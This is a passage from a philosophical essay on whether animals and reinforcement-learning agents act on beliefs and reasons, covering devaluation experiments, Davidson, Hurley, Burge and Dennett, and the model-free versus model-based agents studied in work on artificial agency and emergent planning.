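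Associations might explain even more than this. *What can associative learning do for planning?* uses a model of associative learning to simulate two studies in which apes and ravens seemed to plan ahead. The model reproduces the main patterns in the results, and the paper concludes that associative learning may explain such behaviour.

One way to answer the objection is to look for behaviour that simpler kinds of association can't explain. Rats might press a lever just because they associate it with food and are attracted to it, and the attraction might weaken once the food is disgusting. To rule this out, Dickinson and colleagues (1996) trained rats to push a pole one way for one food and the other way for another, so that the pole was equally associated with both. When the experimenters made one food less attractive, the rats pushed less often in the direction that had earned it. A general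 attraction to the pole doesn't explain this, although the rats could still have associated each food with a direction.

One might exclude that as well with a game in which a picture of an apple means that pressing left will win a coconut, and a picture of a coconut means that pressing right will win an apple. The coconut is the *result* of pressing left but the *signal* for pressing right. If someone merely associates coconuts with movements, thinking about a coconut will make her want to press both ways. To do well, she must keep track of which role it plays. *Resolution of outcome-induced response conflict by humans after extended training* (de Wit, Ridderinkhof and colleagues, 2013) reports that, after a lot of practice with conflicts of this kind, people managed to act on the value of the outcomes and could say which event was a signal and which an outcome. The paper suggests that they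 may have resolved the conflict using propositional knowledge, though it also considers associative explanations. But people can put such rules into words, so we can learn little about rats from their success.

A better reply is to accept that the rat may do all of this by association. In the associative-cybernetic model, one state links pressing to pellets and another registers the pellets' current value to the rat. An experimenter can change the value without changing the link, and the rat's behaviour depends on both. The simpler creature in the table lacked this division. So even if the objection is right, the rat's state can combine with a desire without anything we would want to call inference. That is a good reason to treat the two demands separately.

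The objection matters to Millikan's view because she thought that animals with separate representations of facts and goals must be capable of practical inference. If she means only that the animal has some process for combining the two, the associative model provides one. But if she means that the animal reasons from premises about what is the case and what it wants, the devaluation experiments don't show that rats can reason this way.

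The experiments also leave half of the table untested. They show that a rat will press less for something it no longer wants, but they don't test whether it can use the same belief to do the opposite of what it did before, as the woman can. Suppose a rat occasionally gets sucrose, and pressing a lever cancels the next delivery. While it likes sucrose, it learns to leave the lever alone. Then it becomes ill, tastes sucrose again and finds it disgusting. If the rat could use knowledge of the lever as freely as the woman uses her belief, it would start pressing, although no one had ever rewarded it for pressing. If it had only learned to keep away from the lever, it would have no reason to go near it.

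## Is a state that gives no reasons still a mental state?

If a rat that had come to dislike sucrose pressed a lever to cancel the next delivery, we could explain this by showing that it was reasonable, given what the rat wanted and believed. Philosophers call this a *rationalising explanation*. A toad's snap at a strip of card is harder to explain this way. Some philosophers conclude that nothing in the toad is a thought. Others think that the toad has a very simple thought, or a mental state of some other kind, such as a perception.

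### The dog and the oak tree

Norman Malcolm, a philosopher who thought that dogs have beliefs, described a dog chasing a cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog does not see the swerve, puts its paws on the oak and barks into its branches. Malcolm said that anyone watching would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak, and would very probably be right.

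Donald Davidson's *Rational Animals* (1982) argues that only creatures with language have beliefs, so the dog has none. Davidson first asks what exactly the dog would believe. The oak happens to be the oldest tree in sight. A person could believe that the cat went up the oak without believing that it went up the oldest tree in sight, but it is hard to see what would make it true that the dog had one belief and not the other. It is even hard to say that the dog takes the oak to be a tree, since people who think of something as a tree have many general beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, have leaves and can burn. A creature doesn't need any particular one of these beliefs to think about trees, but it needs at least some of them. On this view, a belief's content depends on its place in a large network of other beliefs. These must mostly fit together logically, so anyone who has even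 one belief must be largely rational.

Davidson admitted that this suggests only that there can't be *much* thought without language. To show that there can't be any, he offered a further argument with two steps:

1. To have a belief, a creature must have the concept of belief.
2. To have the concept of belief, a creature must have language.

Davidson used surprise to argue that believers need the concept of belief. Suppose he believes there is a coin in his pocket, then empties the pocket and finds no coin. A loud bang could startle him whatever he believed, but to be surprised about the coin he must notice a contrast between what he believed before and what he believes now. This requires him to think that his earlier belief was false, which is a belief about a belief. Davidson claimed that any creature with enough beliefs to have any at all must be open to surprises like this. To understand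 that a belief can be false is to have the idea of a world that is the way it is whatever anyone believes.

People who talk to each other must think of themselves as sharing an objective world. Even to disagree about the coin, two people must have the same claim in mind. So having a language is enough for understanding that beliefs can be false. But Davidson's argument also requires that nothing else is enough, and he wrote that he did not know how to show this. He offered an analogy instead. Someone bolted to the ground can tell the direction of a distant object, but to work out how far away it is, he would need to look from a second position. Similarly, Davidson suggested, a creature gets the idea of an objective world only by using language to compare its responses to a thing with another creature's.

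Critics have attacked every part of this argument. The dog might have its own network of beliefs, in which the oak is something cats can climb and dogs can't, and we might lack words for its concepts. Melis and Monsó (2023), in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, similarly allow that animals' concepts may differ from the ones we use to describe their thoughts, but think careful experiments can help us find concepts close to the animals' own.

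The claim that believers need the concept of belief looks even weaker. Melis and Monsó describe a thirsty gazelle that looks round a waterhole, sees no predators and starts to drink, then runs when it hears a rustle in the bushes. It has apparently replaced one belief with the opposite one, but it need not have noticed that it was wrong before. Davidson agreed that changing a belief takes less than being surprised. He needed a reason to think that any creature that can change its beliefs can also be surprised, but he mostly just asserted this.

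Young children are also a problem for Davidson. Hurley describes a test in which a helper sees someone put a reward in one of two boxes, then leaves the room while the boxes change places. When the helper comes back and points to the wrong box, children over five generally choose the other one, but children under four choose the box the helper points to. If the younger children don't yet understand that someone can have a false belief, Davidson's view seems to imply that they have no beliefs, although most of them can talk. He could say that they have a simpler idea of error, which is enough to be surprised about a coin. But a dog that looks around in confusion after someone pretends to throw a ball might have this simpler idea too.

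Davidson didn't deny that we explain what dogs do by saying what they believe, or that this usually works. He compared it to someone who knows nothing about heat-seeking missiles explaining a missile's turns by saying that it wants to destroy a plane. The observer might have no better explanation, and might even be justified in believing this one, but it would be false, because the desire was the designers' and not the missile's. Davidson also held that a thinking creature must be capable of a much richer range of behaviour than a missile is. A dog has no designer, so his case against dogs depends on their range of behaviour, which is far wider than a missile's.

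### Reasons that work only in some places

Hurley agrees with Davidson that an agent who acts for reasons must be able to combine its perceptions and goals in different ways, and to make mistakes. But she denies that this requires language, or concepts that the agent can use in every context. She thinks an animal can have "islands of practical rationality", meaning that it can have its own reasons for acting in one context but be unable to use them in others.

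Her best example is Sheba, a chimpanzee in an experiment by Sarah Boysen. Sheba pointed to one of two dishes of sweets. Another chimpanzee got the sweets in that dish, and Sheba got those in the other. She kept pointing to the fuller dish, although this meant getting less. Boysen had already taught her the numerals from 1 to 4, and now replaced the sweets in the dishes with numerals. Sheba immediately started choosing the smaller number, without further training. When Boysen brought back the sweets, Sheba pointed to the fuller dish again.

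On Hurley's interpretation, the numerals gave Sheba a reason that she couldn't act on, or perhaps didn't have, when she was looking at real food. Alternatively, she may have had the reason all along but been unable to stop herself from reaching for the bigger pile. In a later version, Boysen and colleagues gave five chimpanzees a choice between a dish of sweets and a dish with a numeral. If self-control were the problem, this choice should have been very hard, since the sweets were attractive in themselves and the numeral wasn't. But three of the five did as well as they had with two numerals. Of the other two, one always chose the sweets and the other the numeral. These results favour Hurley's interpretation, but five animals are too few to settle the matter.

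The requirement about mistakes is harder to meet than it sounds. A thermostat does different things in different conditions to reach the same temperature, so it has a little of the flexibility Hurley wants. But nothing in the thermostat determines whether it is failing to reach one target or succeeding in reaching another. Hurley thinks real mistakes become possible when a system controls its behaviour in more complex ways and has a history that gives that behaviour a purpose, though she says she has no knockdown argument for this. She adds that having concepts wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose someone concludes that Ann outranks Cal because Ann outranks Bob and Bob outranks Cal, but never reasons this way about which tree has the most fruit. This person might be failing to apply a general rule, or correctly following a rule that covers only people. Saul Kripke made this puzzle famous,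 and it arises for people who can speak as much as for chimpanzees.

Hurley argues that a reason that works only with numerals can still be a reason, and not just a specialised skill, because people's reasoning is also patchy. Peter Wason showed people four cards marked D, F, 3 and 7 and asked which they would have to turn over to test the rule that any card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The answer is D and 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule. At least nine out of ten people get this wrong. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby found that people do much better when the rule says that anyone who takes a benefit must meet a requirement, so that breaking it is cheating. We still take people who catch a cheat in this way to be acting for reasons.

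This is a good reply, but the cases differ. People can usually see why the 7 matters once we explain it, and can then use the same reasoning with other cards. No one has found a way to explain the rule about the dishes to Sheba so that she can use it with sweets. Wason's task shows that people often fail to carry a reason from one setting to another, but not that an agent could have a reason and be completely unable to carry it over.

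### Two ways of acting for a purpose

Butterfill thinks that philosophers who argue about what it takes to act for a reason are often describing two different things. In his main example, Ashwin buys lilies to cheer Sarah up. This might make sense because she likes lilies, or because she hates them but appreciates being given flowers. What makes one of these Ashwin's actual reason?

A *Mentalist*, such as Davidson, thinks the answer depends on Ashwin's state of mind. Butterfill argues that it can't be enough for Ashwin to act on a belief that Sarah likes lilies. Suppose Richard wants one of his staff to think well of him, and gives her special treatment because he believes she is rich. He also thinks special treatment doesn't impress rich people, but he can't help himself. He acts on his belief that she is rich, yet her wealth isn't his reason. So a Mentalist has to say that agents see their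 reasons *as* reasons, meaning that they have some grasp of how a fact counts in favour of what they are doing.

A *Teleologist*, such as Millikan, thinks the answer depends on what the action is for. Suppose that giving people lilies has cheered them up in the past because they liked lilies, and that this is why Ashwin is giving lilies now. On a simplified version of Millikan's view, Sarah's liking lilies is then his reason, even if he has never thought about his reasons.

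The Mentalist and the Teleologist can agree about an agent's reasons in every ordinary case, so Butterfill looks for cases that only one of them can explain. In the first, a rat presses a lever for sucrose. Butterfill thinks the rat acts for a purpose, but rats probably don't think about their reasons, so the Mentalist can't explain what it does. In the second, Tom is driving Ayesha and wants to impress her. He overtakes recklessly, although he knows that bad driving won't impress her. This is irrational because Ayesha will be unimpressed. But the Teleologist takes an agent's reasons to be the conditions in which his action normally succeeds. Ayesha's being unimpressed can't be one of those conditions, so the Teleologist can't count it among the reasons that bear on what Tom does. Butterfill concludes that neither model fits every case and that there are two kinds of purposive action.

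Both examples are open to question. An associative mechanism might explain the rat's pressing. Butterfill's second defence is that a test for purpose like the one psychologists use on rats doesn't seem to require awareness of reasons, so an animal could pass it without any such awareness. A Teleologist might say that showing off normally works on people who admire daring, and that Tom's mechanism for holding back actions he expects to fail has broken down. This would explain why Tom is irrational and not just unlucky. But that mechanism depends on Tom's own view of what will work, so the Teleologist would be accepting much of the Mentalist's view.

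The two kinds may also differ less than the examples suggest. Hegarty (2025) argues in *Practically Rational Animals* that if an animal reasons about how to reach its goals and comes up with new solutions for itself, it is probably self-conscious. If so, an inventive ape may have some awareness of its reasons even if a rat in a box has none.

### Reasons without reasoning

Dretske (2006), in *Minimal rationality*, requires less than Hurley does. He counts behaviour as minimally rational if the content of one of the agent's states explains it. The agent need not have reasoned about what to do, and the reason need not be a good one. For example, a bird learns to avoid monarch butterflies and so avoids harmless viceroys too. It misses a meal by mistake and probably doesn't deliberate, but on Dretske's theory it avoids viceroys because one of its states represents such butterflies as nasty.

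Being rational in Dretske's sense differs from behaving in a way that helps one to survive, which biologists sometimes also call rational. Melis and Monsó complain that by the biologists' standard even plants are rational. The scarlet gilia, with its changing flowers, would qualify because its behaviour is useful. Dretske's standard excludes the plant but includes the bird, whose behaviour is not useful. Melis's notes for a talk, also called *Are Humans the only Rational Animals?*, treat Dretske's view as a version of *unreflective rationality*, which requires sensitivity to the relevant facts but no thinking about them. One could deny that animals are rational in this sense by denying that they have states that are about anything.

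However, a state's content can explain behaviour without making it reasonable. Suppose the bird develops a taste for bitter food but keeps avoiding monarchs out of habit. The state's content still explains how the avoidance began, but given what the bird now likes, it no longer has any reason to avoid them. Dretske's standard doesn't guarantee that behaviour will change when desires do. He could reply that this is why he called it *minimal*, but he would then have to accept that some habits meet it.

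Information helps explain even rigid behaviour. *A role for representations in inflexible behavior* proposes a test that changes the information a sensory state carries while keeping its causal role the same. If every small moving thing near a toad turned into cardboard, the toad's midbrain cells would still make it snap, but it would starve. The wiring may be enough to explain why the toad snaps, but the information those cells normally carry helps explain why snapping gets it food.

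### Seeing without reasons

Tyler Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) gives the strongest argument that content of the right kind is enough for a mental state. Burge thinks philosophers like Davidson made perception depend on abilities that come later, such as language and reasoning. He thinks the science of vision already shows what sets perception apart from simpler responses.

When a friend walks away down a long corridor, her image on your retina shrinks, but she doesn't look as if she is shrinking. This is an example of *perceptual constancy*, the ability to represent a thing's size, shape or colour as staying the same while the stimulation it causes changes. This is hard because the height of the image depends on *s*/*d*, where *s* is the person's height and *d* is their distance from you. A 1.8-metre man 6 metres away and a 0.9-metre child 3 metres away both give 0.3, so their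 images are the same height. The visual system can tell them apart only by using other cues to distance, which can mislead it. In a room that Adelbert Ames designed, one back corner is much further away than the other but looks equally close, so a person standing in it looks tiny.

Psychologists explain such cases by describing how the visual system estimates size accurately in normal conditions and why it gets size wrong in the Ames room. The state's accuracy or inaccuracy is therefore part of the explanation. For Burge, this makes the state a genuine representation, and a mental one.

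But a perceptual state isn't a belief. Its content is more like "that small person over there" than "that person is small". It doesn't contain anything like "not" or "if", so it can't be a premise or a conclusion. Burge denies that it gives the perceiver a reason. If you see a small person in the corner, you don't have reasons for seeing her that way. You are usually right to trust what you see, though. Burge calls this kind of support *entitlement*, because you can have it without being able to understand or explain it.

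Burge distinguishes perception from *sensory registration*. A state registers something if it reliably correlates with it and has the biological function of doing so. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that align them with the Earth's magnetic field, which leads them down into water with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to the surface, where they die. Dretske and others were inclined to call this misrepresentation. Burge says that the magnetic field, the swimming and the fact that swimming this way used to keep the bacteria alive explain everything that happens. The bacteria fail to do something that helps them survive, but this failure is practical, not an inaccuracy. Adding that they represent the safe water as lying upwards would explain nothing more. He would say the same about many simple responses to light and chemicals. Even in people, early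 stages of vision, such as the subdoxastic state that registers binocular disparity, are only steps on the way to a perception.

Experiments by Jörg-Peter Ewert and others suggest that toads choose prey partly by its real size at different distances, not just by the size of its image on the retina. If so, on Burge's account, the toad may *see* a small moving thing in front of it without believing anything about it. That seems a better description than saying that the toad has a belief about food or that it has only a reflex.

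A critic can object that things without minds also seem to meet Burge's standard. A digital camera corrects for the colour of the light, so a white shirt comes out white both at noon and under a lamp. This looks a lot like colour constancy. Plants have internal clocks that can run fast or slow. Antony Dodd and colleagues found in 2005 that thale cress grew faster and survived better when its clock's period matched the length of the day, so the clock's accuracy apparently helps to explain how well the plant does.

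Burge might reply that the camera gets its standard of accuracy from its makers, and that the plant's clock doesn't represent any particular thing in the plant's surroundings. But the reply about plants adds a requirement, since a clock can be accurate or inaccurate without picking out an object. So Burge seems right that some mental states give no reasons, but we can't tell from accuracy alone which states are mental. Aguilera Dreyse (2013), in *Mindedness*, draws a stricter conclusion. He argues that we sometimes need computations to explain behaviour but have no justification for attributing a mind, and that some authors attribute minds to insects too readily.

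### Is the pattern enough?

Dennett holds that a creature has beliefs if treating it as rational predicts its behaviour well, whatever is inside it. In *True Believers*, he imagines a Martian who can predict everything on Earth by calculating where each particle will go. A woman answers the phone, and an ordinary listener gathers from what she says that her husband is bringing his boss home for dinner. The listener can easily predict that a car with two people in it will soon pull up outside, but the Martian can predict this only by an enormous calculation. If the Martian never treats people as having beliefs, it will miss a real pattern, that the husband would still have arrived by another route if the usual road had been closed. Dennett's main argument is that our talk of beliefs is about patterns like this, and we decide what people believe without looking inside their heads.

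Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine designed to show that sensible behaviour is not enough for intelligence. Its programmers write down every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's remarks are sensible. Each time a person types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and types the next line. It could talk sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block says that all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers. Whether something is intelligent must therefore depend partly on how it produces its behaviour.

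Dennett and his supporters reply that no one could ever build this machine. Suppose that a person could type any of a thousand sensible remarks at each turn, which is surely an underestimate. After 30 turns there would be 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, different conversations, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Anything that really could talk like this would have to work out its replies in some cleverer way. Millikan, in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, quotes a passage in which Dennett compares such cases to an imaginary object that attracts iron but has none of a magnet's internal structure. Physicists who found one would have more important questions to answer than what to call it. Hurley also dismisses worries about look-up tables as irrelevant to biology.

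Block had already granted that his machine was impossible in practice. He needed it only to be conceivable, since he was asking what intelligence is, not how to detect it. This seems right. If the machine isn't intelligent, then intelligence isn't just a pattern in behaviour, even if the pattern is a good sign of it. Dennett's reply explains why we can trust that sign in the real world, where nothing produces the pattern by looking up answers.

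Millikan also argues that if "she is rational" means only that her behaviour fits a certain pattern, it can't explain why she behaves as she does. It would be like explaining why Johnny was born on a weekday by saying that he is in this room and that every boy in this room was born on a weekday. Bennett makes the related point in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* that facts about what an animal thinks couldn't help to explain its behaviour if they were just facts about its behaviour.

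Millikan argues that we expect a creature that has behaved rationally so far to go on doing so because we assume that natural selection, or something natural selection designed, made it that way. She compares this to seeing one corner of a sheet of paper, where the ink marks look like the streets around a friend's house in Stockholm. You could expect the rest of the sheet to match the rest of Stockholm only if you thought someone had drawn a map. She thinks Dennett would accept this explanation. If he does, his predictions depend on an assumption about what produced the behaviour.

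### A quarrel over a word?

These philosophers are partly answering different questions.

| | What the conditions are for | The conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Having any belief or desire | A network of beliefs, a grasp of error and a language |
| Hurley | Having reasons of one's own for acting | Means and ends that can recombine, and the possibility of mistakes |
| Butterfill | Acting for a purpose, or acting for a reason | A function for the first, awareness of reasons for the second |
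| Dretske | Acting for a reason, minimally | A state whose content explains the behaviour |
| Burge | Perceiving | States whose accuracy helps to explain how perception works |
| Dennett | Being a believer | Behaviour that we can predict by assuming rationality |

The blog post *McDowell on rational animals* (2010) discusses John McDowell's distinction between responding to reasons and responding to reasons *as such*. A gazelle that runs from a lion responds to a reason for running. A person can also think of the lion as a reason to run, and ask whether it is a good one. Some of the disagreement disappears once we draw this distinction, because Davidson and the Mentalist are mainly interested in what the person can do, while Dretske is content with what the gazelle does. Hurley says she wouldn't mind if someone described the animals she discusses as having rudimentary concepts, because her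 argument doesn't depend on the label.

The dispute between Dretske and Hurley about habits also looks verbal. Both can accept that an overtrained rat will keep pressing a lever for food it has come to dislike. If the pressing meets Dretske's conditions, he can say that the rat is acting for a minimal sort of reason. Hurley would deny that the rat has a reason of its own, but she and Dretske would expect it to behave in the same way.

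In other cases, the positions lead to different predictions. If Davidson is right, no animal without language should be able to tell that it was wrong to trust its evidence. Melis and Monsó suggest testing this with *undermining defeaters*, facts that remove the support for a belief without supporting the opposite belief. Suppose an ape chooses a cup because it hears a rattle when someone shakes it, then discovers that the rattle came from the person's bracelet. This discovery doesn't suggest that the food is in the other cup. An ape that simply follows the strongest cue would therefore have no new cue to follow, while one that had treated the rattle as evidence should become less sure and perhaps look for more information before choosing again. Melis and Monsó think there is already some evidence that animals can do this.

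A 2025 study by Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues, *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, comes close to such a test. The chimpanzees got one clue about which box held food, and then a clue that pointed to another box. They kept their first choice if the new clue was weaker and switched if it was stronger. But a strong clue might have a stronger effect even on an animal that never thinks about evidence, so the cases where a clue loses its support are more informative. In a reply to Melis and Monsó, Niederl recommends looking more broadly at whether animals respond to *higher-order reasons*, reasons that bear on how good other reasons are.

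If Hurley is right that symbols gave Sheba a reason she couldn't otherwise use, Sheba should do well with coloured tokens that stand for amounts but still fail with nuts or pieces of fruit. If her problem was self-control, she should do better with sweets when she isn't hungry, even without symbols. Burge's distinction can be tested in the toad by changing the cues to distance while keeping the image of the prey the same size. The toad should then treat the prey as larger or smaller, whereas an animal that registered only the size of the image would respond as before.

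We could distinguish even Block's machine from a person if we could alter it. If we deleted one line from its table, it would lose one reply at one point in one conversation and otherwise carry on as before. But a woman who stopped believing that her brother was away would answer many questions differently, and she might also check whether he had taken the bottle from the fridge.

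## Do agents trained by reward act on thoughts or on learned responses?

Machines allow a cleaner version of the devaluation test than animals do. To change what a rat wants, an experimenter has to make it ill or let it eat its fill, and she can't be sure that nothing else about it has changed. In a computer program that has learned to find food in a simulated maze, she can change the value of one food and leave everything else alone. She can also copy the program first. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, point out that the right comparison for a trained machine is an identical copy that has not had the same treatment, whereas nobody can copy a person. After the test, she can look inside the program to see what produced its behaviour.

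### Correct answers and rewards

In *supervised learning*, a system learns from examples that come with the correct answer. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories this way. For each training photograph, it gave every category a probability, and an algorithm then adjusted the strengths of the network's connections to make the correct label more probable next time.

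In *reinforcement learning*, a system acts, then receives a number called the reward and a new state of its environment. It isn't told which action would have been best. For example, a program called DQN learned to play Atari games as well as people do, using only the pixels on the screen and changes in the score. Its moves affected what appeared on the screen next, whereas AlexNet's answer to one photograph didn't affect which one it saw next.

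Butlin argues that AlexNet meets Dretske's conditions for action governed by belief. After training, a pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas. That pattern makes AlexNet give "panda" a high probability, and it came to have this effect because of the correlation. Yet AlexNet doesn't seem to pursue anything. It has the function of classifying pictures, but a heart also has a function without being an agent.

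Butlin therefore adds a requirement, which he calls the *instrumental view*. An agent must have learned to respond selectively to its inputs. Information about which inputs follow which outputs must have influenced that learning, and the learning must have had the function of promoting some kind of feedback over a whole episode. DQN qualifies because it can learn to make a move that scores nothing now but leads to a high score later, whereas AlexNet can't learn anything like this.

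On this view, a program that learns which of several slot machines pays best is generally not an agent, because pulling one lever doesn't change the situation it faces next. A program that works out the best route from a map supplied by its programmer isn't one either, because it hasn't learned anything. DQN would still be an agent even after engineers had stopped training it for good, but a second program trained by supervised learning to copy every move DQN makes wouldn't be.

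The slot machines seem to me the most awkward case. Rescorla's rats faced a similar choice, between a lever and a chain in a box that stayed much the same whichever they chose. They avoided the one whose reward had been devalued, which looks like pursuing an outcome, even though neither action was a step towards a better position. Butlin could reply that rats learn sequences of actions in other settings. But then we can use the instrumental view to say what kind of learner the rat is, and we still need the devaluation test to find out why it pulled the chain.

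### How an action gets its value

Suppose an agent stands at a junction in a maze. The room on the left has food worth 10, and the room on the right has food worth 6. Turning left brings no reward in itself, so the agent needs a way to connect the turn with the food that comes later.

DQN's method, Q-learning, does this with an estimate, Q(s,a), of all the reward that will follow from taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step the agent adjusts its estimate in the direction of the *temporal-difference error*:

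R + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

- R is the reward the agent has just received.
- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.
- Q(s′,a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the new state.
- Q(s,a) is the old estimate for the action the agent has just taken.

The first two terms give a new estimate that takes into account what happened on this step. If it is higher than the old estimate, the action turned out better than expected, and its value goes up.

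Suppose γ is 0.9, all the estimates start at 0, and the agent corrects half of each error. The first time it turns left, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so it learns nothing about turning left. Then it eats the food and the episode ends. The error is now 10 + 0 − 0 = 10, and the estimate for eating in the left-hand room rises to 5. On the next trip, the error for turning left is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so that estimate rises to 2.25. After enough trips, turning left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and turning right is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. These are called *cached values* because the agent looks them up when it chooses and doesn't recalculate them.

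A different agent could use *forward search*, learning where each action leads and, separately, what each food is worth. Butlin describes a program called R-Max that keeps this information in two tables and calculates the total reward of every sequence of actions up to a certain length. At the junction, this agent also gets 9 for left and 5.4 for right. Both agents turn left, so an observer couldn't tell them apart by watching this choice.

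### Spoiling the food

Now the experimenter reduces the first food's value to 0 and lets both agents discover this by eating some outside the maze. Then she puts them back at the junction.

| | Value of turning left | Value of turning right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent with cached values** | 9 | 5.4 | Left |
| **Agent with forward search** | 0.9 × 0 = 0 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | Right |

Eating from the dish did not change the values that the first agent had stored for the junction, so it has to learn from further trips. After the first trip, its estimate for eating in the left-hand room falls from 10 to 5, but its value for turning left is still 9. The second trip lowers that value to 6.75 and the third to 4.5. The agent then turns right on the fourth trip. The agent with forward search turns right straight away, although it too had to try the food first, much as Balleine and Dickinson's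 thirsty rats had to taste the sucrose again.

Engineers call the agent with cached values *model-free* and the one with forward search *model-based*, because only forward search uses a model of the environment. Many neuroscientists use this distinction to explain habits and goal-directed actions in animals. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes a theory in which behaviour depends on whichever estimates are more reliable. Cached values become reliable only after a lot of experience, so forward search controls behaviour early in training and cached values control it later. This would explain why Adams's rats kept pressing after 500 rewards. But *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) mentions more recent accounts in which habits get stronger through repetition. A cached value doesn't rise just because the agent repeats an action, so it may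 be a poor model of some habits.

An agent can also pass the devaluation test without searching forward. *Predictive representations* discusses learners that store a *successor representation*, a summary of which states they can expect to reach later. In the maze, such an agent would store a weight of 0.9 for reaching the first food after turning left, and would store the food's value separately. Once the food is worthless, the agent multiplies 0.9 by 0 and turns right, without simulating any route.

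The experimenter has to change the routes to distinguish this agent from one that searches forward. Suppose each turning leads to a lobby, and a door in each lobby leads to the food. She restores the first food's value and swaps where the doors lead, so that the better food is now on the right. She then starts the agents in the lobbies so they can discover the change. An agent that searches forward can combine the facts that turning right leads to the right-hand lobby and that this lobby now leads to the better food. The other agent goes left because its summary still connects turning left with the better food.

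The devaluation test therefore shows that an agent's knowledge about its actions can combine with a new value. The demand about desires requires this, and the agent with the successor representation meets that demand. The door test is closer to the demand for inference, because it checks whether the agent can combine two pieces of information to reach a conclusion it has never stored.

### Does a cached value represent anything?

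Radical enactivists such as Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think we can explain much of what animals and people do, such as chasing and catching a swirling leaf, without internal representations. But according to *From Fly Detectors to Action Control* (2022), reinforcement learning gives us a way to understand the control of action in terms of representations.

Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) argue in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* that enactivists have the wrong kind of representation in mind. Philosophers have long concentrated on states that indicate what is in front of the animal now, such as the activity of cells in a frog's eye that respond to small, dark, moving things. An estimate of value instead represents reward that hasn't arrived yet, and a model used for forward search represents what would happen if the agent took an action it may never take. Rusanen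 and colleagues say we should judge these states by whether they help the agent get reward rather than by whether they describe the world accurately.

They seem right that representations needn't be detectors, but I think they give up the idea of accuracy too easily. Once the first food is worthless, the agent's cached value of 9 is wrong, because turning left will bring it nothing. An enactivist could reply that the 9 only makes the agent turn left, as any number above 5.4 would. That is true when the agent chooses, but the exact number matters during learning, because the agent compares it with what happens next and corrects it by half the difference. The agent uses the number as a prediction, so it is natural to say that the number can be mistaken.

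A mistaken prediction still needn't be a belief about food. The value of 9 combines what the turn leads to with how good that outcome is, and the agent can't separate the two. A drink or a long series of small rewards could have produced the same 9.

### Does forward search give an agent reasons?

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, distinguishes two levels of agency. Artificial systems that learn by reinforcement, including the agent with cached values, meet plausible conditions for minimal agency. Systems that use a model of their environment for forward search can also do what he thinks we may reasonably call acting for reasons. The agent in the maze turns right because it represents the fact that the other food is on the right, and this fact counts in favour of turning right, given the agent's goal.

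In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung disagrees about the reasons. He argues that agency has five dimensions and that a system can score high on some and low on others. The last column of the table applies his account to the two agents in the maze.

| Dimension | What raises a system's score | The two agents in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| **Goal-directedness** | Attributing goals helps us predict it; at a higher level, it represents outcomes separately from actions | Both have some, but the one with forward search has more |
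| **Autonomy** | It acts without prompting and relies on what it has learned | Both have some |
| **Efficacy** | It changes the world without human help | Both score low, because the maze is simulated |
| **Planning** | It has learned to do things for what they make possible later | Both have some |
| **Intentionality** | It has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons | Neither reflects on its reasons |

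The agents differ clearly only in goal-directedness, and Dung bases his objection to Butlin on this. He thinks what Butlin calls acting for reasons is just a high level of goal-directedness. When someone reaches for a cup, her brain may predict the results of several arm movements and select one of the movements. She isn't aware of these calculations and can't reflect on them, so it would be odd to count them among her reasons. Dung proposes that an agent acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can consider its reasons, then endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether reasons can be an agent's own in other ways.

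This example is less damaging to Butlin's view than it looks. We deny that the arm calculations are the woman's reasons partly because she has other states, such as wanting some tea, that are much better candidates. The maze agent has only the search to guide it, so it has no other states that would be better candidates. Butlin can admit that the agent doesn't think of anything *as* a reason and still say that a fact in favour of turning right explains why it turns right.

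Dung thinks that some present or near-future systems that search forward might have beliefs. On the account he adopts, beliefs must be separate enough from motivation to combine with different goals and with each other. They must also have some internal structure and change in response to new evidence. R-Max partly meets these conditions, since each row of its table links a state and an action to a result, and it chains the rows together when it looks ahead.

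*Agency as a functional kind* (2026) instead defines agency as the ability to model what would happen if one acted in different ways, and allows that artificial systems could have it. On this definition, the system with cached values doesn't count as even a minimal agent.

### Plans that nobody programmed

So far, "model-free" has described both how an agent learns and how it chooses, but an agent that learns without a model may come to use one when it chooses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (2020) notes that processes resembling the use of a model can develop in systems trained by model-free methods.

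The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned to play on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes. Nobody had given it a model of the game or a planning procedure. The researchers counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

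They first looked for the plans with *probes*, small classifiers they trained to read particular information from the network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would step onto it later in the game, and if so from which direction. Another predicted whether the player would push a box off it, and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. This comparison matters because a powerful enough probe might compute a plan itself instead of reading one from the network. These probes were also very simple, and each used the activity for a single square. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) takes a similar precaution with language models by decoding all the steps of a plan at once, so that the decoder can't use its prediction of one step to work out the next.

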